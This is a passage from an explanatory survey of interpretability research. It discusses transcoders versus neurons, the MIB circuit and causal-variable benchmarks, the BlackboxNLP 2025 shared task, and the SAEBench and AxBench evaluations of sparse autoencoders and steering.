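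Labelling and grouping features is still slow, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tries to automate both tasks with a language model. Its pipeline produced useful groupings on 15 reference graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated, but it doesn't use information about where in the prompt and in the model each feature is active, which a person would normally consider.

The most serious challenge to the method's compute-intensive first step has come from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), who both worked on it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they asked what transcoders provide that a model's own MLP neurons don't. They searched 13 open transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these "neuron features" accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter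 model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the neuron features reappeared much more reliably than the others.

They also built a substitute model from neurons alone. They kept only the 50 or so most active neurons for each token and trained one linear correction to the output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, although its reconstruction error was higher. Without the correction, neurons did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025.

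Transcoders kept some advantages over neurons. They were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of the phrases tested, compared with almost none for neurons. Graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, though those built from TopK transcoders did not. Neuron features were rare in early layers, so the case for using neurons is weaker there.

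Ameisen and colleagues had pointed out in their first paper that the rest of the method, including freezing, attribution, pruning and steering, also works with neurons. Using them, a group could trace circuits in a newly released open model without waiting for anyone to train transcoders for it.

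## Testing methods that locate circuits and causal variables

Wang and colleagues identified the 26 heads of their IOI circuit through a long series of patching experiments. Other researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically. These programs always output some set of components, so users need a way to tell whether that set is right, or at least better than another program's.

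### Why earlier results were hard to compare

Mueller and colleagues, who built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), point out that researchers usually tested new methods in their own ways, often on only one or two tasks and models. A method that does well on IOI in GPT-2 Small may do badly on science questions in Llama, and readers of a paper that reported only the first result couldn't know that.

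Two groups could also use the same task and model and still get scores that can't be compared. To test a circuit, a researcher has to ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with zeros, averages over many sentences, or activations from a counterfactual input. These choices remove different information. Averages over sentences with unrelated names remove nearly all information about which names the sentence contains, while activations from a sentence with "John" and "Mary" swapped change only which of the two is repeated.

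The groups might also disagree about what a good circuit is. Two heads in GPT-2 Small make the model less likely to give the correct name on IOI. They belong in the circuit if the goal is to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes, but not if the goal is to find the parts that help it answer. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for both goals, and sometimes searched for a circuit with one goal and scored it by the other.

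### InterpBench and RAVEL

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't directly check whether a method has found it. In 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues partly addressed this problem with InterpBench, a set of small transformers they trained to contain circuits they had designed. Researchers can compare a method's answer with these known circuits.

MIB includes one model of this type. Mueller and colleagues trained it for 70 hours on a single H100 to do the IOI task with a simplified version of the known circuit. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each and represents each token with 64 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. Most methods score the importance of every edge, or connection between two components, so the researchers can calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge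 from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing should get about 0.5.

InterpBench is limited to simple tasks because people have to design its circuits by hand. A network trained to follow such a design may also be quite unlike one that learned its own way of doing a task.

RAVEL, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can separate facts that a model stores together. When a language model reads "Paris", its activations carry the city's country, continent and language. Suppose a researcher replaces the part thought to represent the country with the corresponding part from "Tokyo". The model should now say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that it is in Europe and that people there speak French. A method can fail by replacing so much that the other answers change too, or too little to change the country.

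### Tasks, models and data in MIB

Mueller and 22 colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". The group includes developers of InterpBench, RAVEL, NNsight, pyvene and circuit-tracer. Most of the 23 work at universities, and none lists an affiliation with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although Google and an OpenAI grant programme funded some of the work.

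The benchmark includes IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had already studied them. Few had studied the other two tasks, which were added because researchers who keep returning to the same tasks may develop methods that work only on those tasks.

| Task | Example | Training examples | Private test examples | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 1,000 | all four |
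| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 51,800 | 2,000 | Llama |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 110 | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | 3,370 | 1,774 | Gemma, Llama |

The four language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers left out combinations where the model can't do the task, because there would be no successful computation to locate. They also left Qwen and Gemma out of arithmetic, because those models process numbers one digit at a time. ARC has an easy set and a challenge set, and they tested only Llama on the challenge set. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task, plus the InterpBench model.

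Llama is on the IOI list although it gives the right name only 71% of the time. It always ranks the right name above the wrong one, and the circuit scores depend on that comparison.

Every example has fixed counterfactuals, so entrants can't improve their scores by choosing convenient ones. Each IOI sentence has eight. In their April 2025 preprint, Mueller and colleagues tested circuits with the counterfactual that replaces the repeated name with a third name, but in the published paper they used the one that repeats the other name instead. These two counterfactuals isolate different parts of the computation, so scores from the preprint and the paper aren't strictly comparable.

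Researchers can download the training, validation and public test sets. To get a score on the private test set, they upload their circuits to the Hugging Face site, where MIB's software runs the test. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that are not in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should score poorly.

### How MIB scores a circuit

A researcher who has scored every edge still has to decide how many to keep, and the result depends heavily on that choice. MIB therefore tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

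f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component set to its counterfactual value. This is the same scale that researchers use for activation patching: at 0 the circuit recovers nothing, and at 1 it matches the full model.

If k is the share of edges in the circuit, plotting f against k gives a curve. Mueller and colleagues calculate two areas from it, one for each meaning of faithfulness:

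- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It rewards methods that find components that help the model answer correctly, so higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. It rewards methods whose circuits prefer the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, so 0 is best.

Here is an invented example with only four sizes:

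| Share of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

The CPR is almost exactly 1 because the surplus at the larger sizes makes up for the shortfall at the smaller ones. In the CMD, both count as errors. (The curve crosses 1 somewhere between the second and third sizes, where the true distance is 0. The rule uses only the sampled values and misses this.)

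The value of 1.2 is valid because some components push the model towards the wrong answer, as the two contrary heads do on IOI. A circuit that leaves them out can promote the right name more strongly than the full model does, which makes f greater than 1. If this happens at enough circuit sizes, the CPR also exceeds 1, and it has no upper limit. On IOI in Gemma, one method's CPR was 3.20. A very high CPR therefore means that the method is good at finding helpful components, but not that the circuit describes the model well.

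The researchers build separate circuits for the two metrics. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD they keep those with the largest absolute scores, so as to include strongly harmful edges.

Large circuits dominate both areas. Of MIB's ten circuit sizes, the one with half the edges accounts for 40% of the score, while the six with 5% of the edges or fewer together account for about 7%. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything at 2%, its CMD would still be only about 0.015. Two methods whose scores differ by one or two hundredths can therefore differ greatly on small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read.

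The same arithmetic explains the scores for random circuits. A random half of GPT-2's edges recovers almost none of the behaviour on IOI, so nearly all of the area comes from the last interval. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the figures Mueller and colleagues report.

### Which circuit methods did best

The most direct method is to patch every edge separately and measure the effect. This takes one run per edge. Mueller and colleagues excluded anything that needed more than a week, so they could use this method only on the smaller models.

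Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a few runs. For an edge from component u to component v,

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) × slope

where a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, and the slope is how quickly the logit difference changes with v's input. If an output changes by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is poor when the slope changes along the way, as it often does in a neural network. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the counterfactual and the original. One version takes these points at the model's input, and a slower version takes them separately at each layer.

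Mask optimisation trains an on–off switch for each edge, aiming to turn off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the version in MIB, handles many edges at once, but for the larger models it needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. Information flow routes, which use no interventions, keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

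| Method | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Llama on multiple choice | AUROC, InterpBench model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, each layer | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation (UGS) | 0.97 | 0.03 | not run | 0.74 |
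| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs had the best average on both scores across all the combinations. Mask optimisation was competitive on CMD but not on CPR, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, not to improve on it. Methods that score whole components instead of edges did badly, partly because including a component is scored as including all of its outgoing edges.

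Exact patching did extremely well on GPT-2 but had a CMD of 0.49 on IOI in Qwen, where EAP-IG on inputs got 0.02. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain its poor result in Qwen. Testing edges one at a time also misses edges that can compensate for each other, such as those involving the backup heads on IOI.

The methods rank differently on the InterpBench model. Exact patching got an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance, and EAP-IG on inputs did no better than information flow routes, which did far worse on the real models. EAP also did slightly better on the InterpBench model when it used averages instead of counterfactual activations (0.78 against 0.73), whereas on IOI in GPT-2 its CMD was much worse with averages (0.29 against 0.03). Mueller and colleagues say that counterfactual methods are expected to do well on the real models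 because the scoring also uses counterfactual activations. Some of these methods' lead may therefore come from this match. The InterpBench model is the only one of the five whose correct circuit is known, but one tiny model isn't enough to decide which ranking is more trustworthy.

Most scores barely changed on the private test sets. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG on inputs had a CPR of 1.89, slightly higher than before, so its circuit also works for new names. On the ARC challenge set, however, the same method's CPR in Llama fell from 0.98 on the public questions to 0.31 on the private ones, close to the 0.25 for random edges, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. The edges that helped on the public questions may not help on new ones, but such a large change in one score and none in the other could also mean there is a problem in the evaluation.

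### Locating a single variable

A circuit shows which components take part in a task but not what any of them represents. In MIB's other track, researchers begin with a causal model, a short algorithm that they suspect the network follows. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a variable, and researchers try to find where, if anywhere, the network stores it.

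The test is an interchange intervention. The network reads "17+25=", where the algorithm carries a 1. The researcher replaces the part of its activation thought to hold the carry with the same part from a run on "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If the researcher has found the right part, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs that the network answers correctly without the intervention.

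Interchange interventions can also separate two variables that usually change together. For multiple-choice questions, the suspected algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has options labeled A, B, C and D, and the answer is D. The counterfactual question has options labeled E, Z, F and L, and the answer is F, in third place. Replacing only the original position with the counterfactual one should make the model answer C, the third letter in the original question, while replacing the letter should make it answer F.

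To replace part of an activation, an entrant needs a featurizer, a mapping that re-expresses the activation so that single concepts can be located and changed. Entrants also have to supply its inverse, which turns the altered version back into an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, learns a featurizer by training. It looks for a small set of directions, at right angles to one another, that hold the variable. If these directions are the columns of a matrix Q, and h_b and h_c are the activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, the new activation is

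h = h_b + QQᵀ(h_c − h_b)

The product QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions, so the rest of the original activation stays the same. Training adjusts Q so that the network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. DAS therefore requires the researcher to specify the variable in advance and provide examples of what should happen when it changes.

### How SAE features compared with neurons

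Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to replace in an activation. One learns a mask that selects some of the activation's numbers, which they call neurons. Another learns the same kind of mask over SAE features, using the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. The simplest replaces the whole activation.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B as percentages averaged over layers. The RAVEL column comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on MIB.

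| Method | Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | Carried 1 (addition) | Country of a city (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 54 | 58 |
| Mask over neurons | 66 | 47 | 53 |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 | 38 | 50 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 35 | 47 |

DAS had the highest average on all of these variables and nearly all the others in the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model.

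The result for SAEs is more informative because both masks learn from the same examples, so the comparison tests only whether SAE features are better units than the activation's own numbers. The two papers report 16 such comparisons across Gemma and Llama, on multiple choice, ARC, addition and RAVEL. SAE features did worse in 15 and equally well in one. If SAEs split activations into the concepts the model uses, a mask should have found the right answer's position or a city's country more easily among their features.

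The MIB preprint came out a month after Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with SAE probes. Samuel Marks's objection to their test applies less to MIB's, because MIB measures how well a method isolates a concept, not how well a classifier generalises. But MIB's test covers only variables that researchers specified beforehand, so it can't show whether SAEs help discover concepts nobody thought to look for.

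Some high scores in this track are weak evidence that a method has isolated a causal variable. Replacing the whole activation scores 100% on the multiple-choice letter in its best layer, although its average across layers is poor. Late in the network, the last token's activation contains the answer the model is about to give, so replacing all of it transfers the answer along with everything else. It is harder to score well this way on the average over layers or on the position variable.

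The scores for the carried 1 may instead be low because the models don't compute one. Mueller and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that the models may not store the variable along straight directions. The first explanation would fit the attribution graphs of addition, in which researchers found features that act like entries in a lookup table instead of a carrying step.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

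BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on how language-processing networks work. In 2025 its organisers used MIB for a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and one team submitted two to the variable track.

Philipp Mondorf's team submitted a "hybrid" entry that, according to Arad and colleagues, averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a mask-optimisation method. The mask method starts from the EAP-IG scores, so it needs less training than it would from scratch. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues also tried taking the highest or lowest score for each edge, but the average worked best.

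Yaniv Nikankin's team kept the EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of the data and negative on another, so the team recalculated the scores on many samples and dropped the edges whose sign wasn't stable. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges. Nicolò Brunello's team scored complete paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges.

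| Method | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Llama on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (existing) | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, inputs (existing) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.14 |
| Exact edge patching (existing) | 2.30 | 1.21 | not run |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | not submitted |
| Stable-edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.45 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | not submitted |

The ensemble had the best CPR on IOI, scoring 2.43 in GPT-2 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues consider stable-edge selection especially strong on CMD, but it matched or beat the best existing method on only four of the nine model-task combinations for which it has a score. On multiple choice in Llama, it scored 0.45, five times as far from the full model as plain EAP at 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

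The gains are also smaller than the table suggests. Arad and colleagues label all these figures as private-test results, but those for the existing methods match the public-test results in the MIB paper. On the private set, Mueller and colleagues report 1.89 for EAP-IG and 2.39 for exact patching on IOI in GPT-2. By that comparison, stable-edge selection gained nothing there and the ensemble was only 0.04 ahead of exact patching. (For EAP on multiple choice in Llama, the private figure is 0.12 instead of 0.09, which makes little difference.)

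An ensemble that matches exact patching could still be useful if it were much faster, but the organisers didn't measure running times. Mondorf's team also submitted results only for GPT-2 and Qwen, the two smallest language models in the competition, so the competition didn't show whether the team's approach works on a model with billions of parameters. The team may not have had enough computing time to test the larger models before the deadline.

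In the variable track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. In Llama, the simpler version raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but the average for the carried 1 stayed at about 53%.

These gains don't yet establish that the new methods found something real. Arad and colleagues cite evidence that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can locate almost any variable, even one the network doesn't contain, because the featurizer learns to compute the variable itself. They call for more controls. An obvious one would be to run the same training on a network that can't do the task, where a good method should fail.

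Participation was low for a competition its organisers describe as community-wide, and the teams overlapped. Hirlimann's entry had nine authors, eight of whom were also on Mondorf's team. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped build MIB and organise the shared task, co-authored Nikankin's entry. Nothing in the results suggests that this gave the team an advantage, and the 0.45 is some evidence against it. But a private test set offers less assurance when some entrants also run the competition.

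### MIB and InterpBench in 2026

Researchers have continued to use MIB to test new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to test RelP, an attribution method that changes how gradients pass through the model. The researchers ran RelP on Llama-3.1 with three random seeds. Because MIB is a common benchmark, they could take the competing methods' scores from the MIB paper instead of running those methods themselves.

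They also note that MIB's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, whereas their main experiments trace circuits between individual neurons. A good MIB score is therefore only indirect evidence about the fine-grained circuits that they and the researchers who use transcoders want to find.

Both tracks also leave much of the explaining to people. A program can identify 26 heads, but people still have to work out that some detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents what its researchers call the first benchmark for this step, in which language-model agents try to explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together. The researchers built it on InterpBench, where the circuit's designers chose each component's role in advance.

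## Testing sparse autoencoders and steering methods

In MIB, SAE features were no better than the individual dimensions of the activation vector at isolating a variable researchers had chosen in advance. Researchers also use SAEs to look for concepts they hadn't thought of and to steer models, and other benchmarks test these uses.

SAEs are difficult to test because researchers have no list of the concepts a language model represents to compare an SAE's dictionary with. Developers of new designs have mostly relied on the two quantities that training already optimises, reconstruction error and the number of active features (L0). They counted a design as an improvement if it gave a lower error at the same L0.

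An SAE can do well by this standard and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. This SAE could have a separate feature for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct them all perfectly but explain nothing about the model.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

SAEBench scores an SAE on eight tests, which a single script can run:

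- Loss recovered. The software replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means no harm, and 0 means the model does as badly as it would with the activation set to zero.
- Automated interpretability. A language model labels features, and the score depends on how well the labels predict which passages activate them.
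- Sparse probing. A simple classifier tries to detect a concept from a handful of features.
- Feature absorption. This test measures how often narrow features take over from a general one.
- RAVEL. This is the earlier test of changing a city's country without changing its other attributes, applied here to SAE features.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR). Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, so that it confuses profession with gender. They then set the features most related to gender to zero and measure how much of the bias goes away.
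- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Researchers remove the features most related to one class, such as one profession, and check whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.
- Unlearning. Researchers suppress features related to biology and check whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at questions on other subjects.

The 15 authors come from several of the groups that build the field's shared tools. Four are independent researchers, three work at Decode Research and one, Samuel Marks, works at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall list no affiliation in the paper, but all three worked on Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind. They also co-wrote the March 2025 post in which their team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

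Sparse probing doesn't require a list of all the concepts a model represents. Researchers pick one concept that people can label, such as whether a review is positive. They compute each feature's average activation on positive and negative reviews, keep the k features with the largest differences, and train a linear classifier on those alone. If k is 1, the classifier does well only if a single feature matches the concept.

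Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features and got 72% accuracy with one feature and 85% with five. Karvonen and colleagues report 65% for the same kind of probe on the activation's own numbers, in the same layer of the same model. SAE features therefore match these concepts better than individual numbers do. But different SAE designs got similar scores, so sparse probing does little to show which design is best.

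Feature absorption results from the training loss, which includes a penalty λ for each active feature. On a passage about pigs, an SAE with separate "mammal" and "pig" features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If training adds the "mammal" direction to the "pig" feature, that feature can reconstruct the activation by itself, so the penalty falls to λ and the error stays the same. Training therefore favours a "mammal" feature that responds to every mammal except pigs and any others that have their own features. Someone who used the "mammal" feature to find passages about mammals would miss the passages about those animals.

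The absorption test uses first letters because the right answer is known for every word. An SAE's feature for words starting with S may activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. The software finds the main features for each letter, looks for words on which they fail, and checks whether other features supply the missing information.

### How Matryoshka SAEs did

Karvonen and Rager trained more than 200 SAEs for the benchmark, using seven designs and three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. They trained each SAE on a middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia 160M. They used the same amount of training data for every SAE, which makes the designs easier to compare than if the SAEs had been published separately.

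The most distinctive results came from the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls. Its training loss adds up several reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only a small group of features at the start of the dictionary, x̂₂ uses a larger group that includes the first, and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. The smallest group has too few features to include one for "pig", so x̂₁ has to use the "mammal" feature to reconstruct passages about pigs. This should keep the "mammal" feature active on those passages and so reduce absorption.

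Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight tests (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at an L0 between about 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. But Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, so a developer who used only the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, would have rejected them.

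Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 features had similarly mixed effects. It improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design but worsened absorption for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs and generally rose for Matryoshka. The tradeoff probably arises because larger dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones, which are easier to describe individually but harder to use together.

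However, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others at L0 values above 200, and their lead in SCR disappeared on Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model doesn't represent concepts like professions well enough for the test to work.

SAEBench concludes that gains on the usual measures don't reliably lead to better practical performance. The results support the slightly weaker claim that these gains don't predict scores on the other tests. Sparse probing and absorption are diagnostic, as the paper acknowledges, and the absorption test uses tasks that don't require an SAE, such as finding words that start with S. Unlearning is the closest to a practical task, and Matryoshka SAEs didn't lead on it. Even that test was weak, because Gemma 2 2B could answer only one of the existing question sets, on biology, well enough for it to be usable.

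Karvonen and colleagues concede several other limitations. The tests that need labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of each dictionary, and some are noisy. None of the tests measures what a researcher learns from studying features by hand. The researchers also advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Methods without SAEs did better on several of the tasks, so SAEBench can help a researcher choose between SAEs but not decide whether to use one at all.

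### AxBench compares SAEs with the alternatives

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford University, made that comparison in *AxBench* for two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. AxBench uses pyvene to alter activations.

The team took 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it, and Gemma wrote ordinary ones that didn't. Each concept's 144 training examples cost less than a cent in total. The evaluation set also contained harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, one might mention a bank that lends money.

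Three of the methods matter most for the comparison with SAEs:

- Difference-in-means (DiffMean) subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, as Marks and Tegmark did to find truth directions.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the paper, trains a single direction to do both detection and steering.
- Prompting leaves the activations alone. A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

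To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary requests per concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one using five of the requests, and scored the responses to the other five. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the request and whether it was fluent. If the ratings are a, b and c, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

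score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, as does one that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the request. This matters because stronger steering made responses less relevant with every method.

The detection scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All figures are averages over the four layers, and each tie counts as half a win in the last column.

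| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) | Concepts on which it steered better than an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
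| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting steered better than every method that adds a direction to the activations, in both models and all four layers. Its lead was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07, than in the smaller model, where it scored about 0.7. Presumably the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering vectors.

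The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of prompting and DiffMean, but SAEs steered better than four other methods that work on activations, including linear probes. SAEs came third among the eight such methods that Wu and colleagues tested, most of which steered badly.

The detection results suggest that the labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance. When the researchers chose the best feature using training examples instead of labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contained a useful feature for the concept, but the label was attached to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which they say tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. However, a method that only counts words scored 0.914, so detecting these concepts requires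 little knowledge of what happens inside the model.

Choosing the feature with the training examples gave better labels but slightly lowered the steering score. Linear probes show the same mismatch, ranking among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction in the activations can reliably accompany a concept without being one that the model uses to write about it.

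### Whether better feature selection makes SAEs good at steering

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Researchers usually choose features by the text that activates them, but this is a poor guide to how the features affect the output. The paper distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens.

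To tell the two apart, the researchers apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it should promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature. They then measure the rise in

(1 − r / V) × p

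where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all the tokens the model could produce, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that strengthening the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the listed tokens.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Across 100 features from each layer, input features were mostly in the first half of the model and output features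 in the last third. Few features scored highly on both.

The researchers then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and dropped SAE features whose output scores were below a threshold. They took the scores for the other methods from the AxBench paper.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a threshold | 0.293 | 0.387 |
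| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Much of the improvement came before they filtered anything. In layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 when they repeated the test, and filtering then raised it to 0.470. They suggest that different requests or an unstable judge could explain the first rise.

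A difference in the arithmetic may also have contributed. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five responses and then took the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues seem to have taken the harmonic mean for each response first. For example, if one response gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and another gets 0, 2 and 2, each scores 0 separately, but their average ratings of 1, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.2. ReFT-r1 and LoRA might also have scored higher if their ratings had been averaged first, so the SAEs' apparent lead over ReFT-r1 in layer 31 is uncertain.

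The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the other methods were scored on every concept. Users still need another method to steer towards a concept whose feature fails the threshold.

The evidence for the main idea is stronger than the evidence for the comparison. In the repeated test, requests and scoring stayed the same, and the threshold of 0.1 nearly doubled the score in layer 20. In a separate test, removing random features instead of those with low output scores made no significant difference. The output score is also fairly quick to compute, at six seconds per feature on one GPU, or a little over a day for a dictionary of 16,000 features. But even the filtered SAEs scored only about half as high as prompting.

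*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs can come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This is further evidence that the dictionaries contain better features than Neuronpedia's labels had suggested. However, using supervision gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find directions without labelled examples.

Steering with more features doesn't reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking features and finds that none of them gives steady improvement as more top-ranked features are added. Beyond a certain number, features with little or harmful effect outweigh the useful ones. Researchers still don't agree on how to choose features for steering.

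### CE-Bench and scoring without a language-model judge

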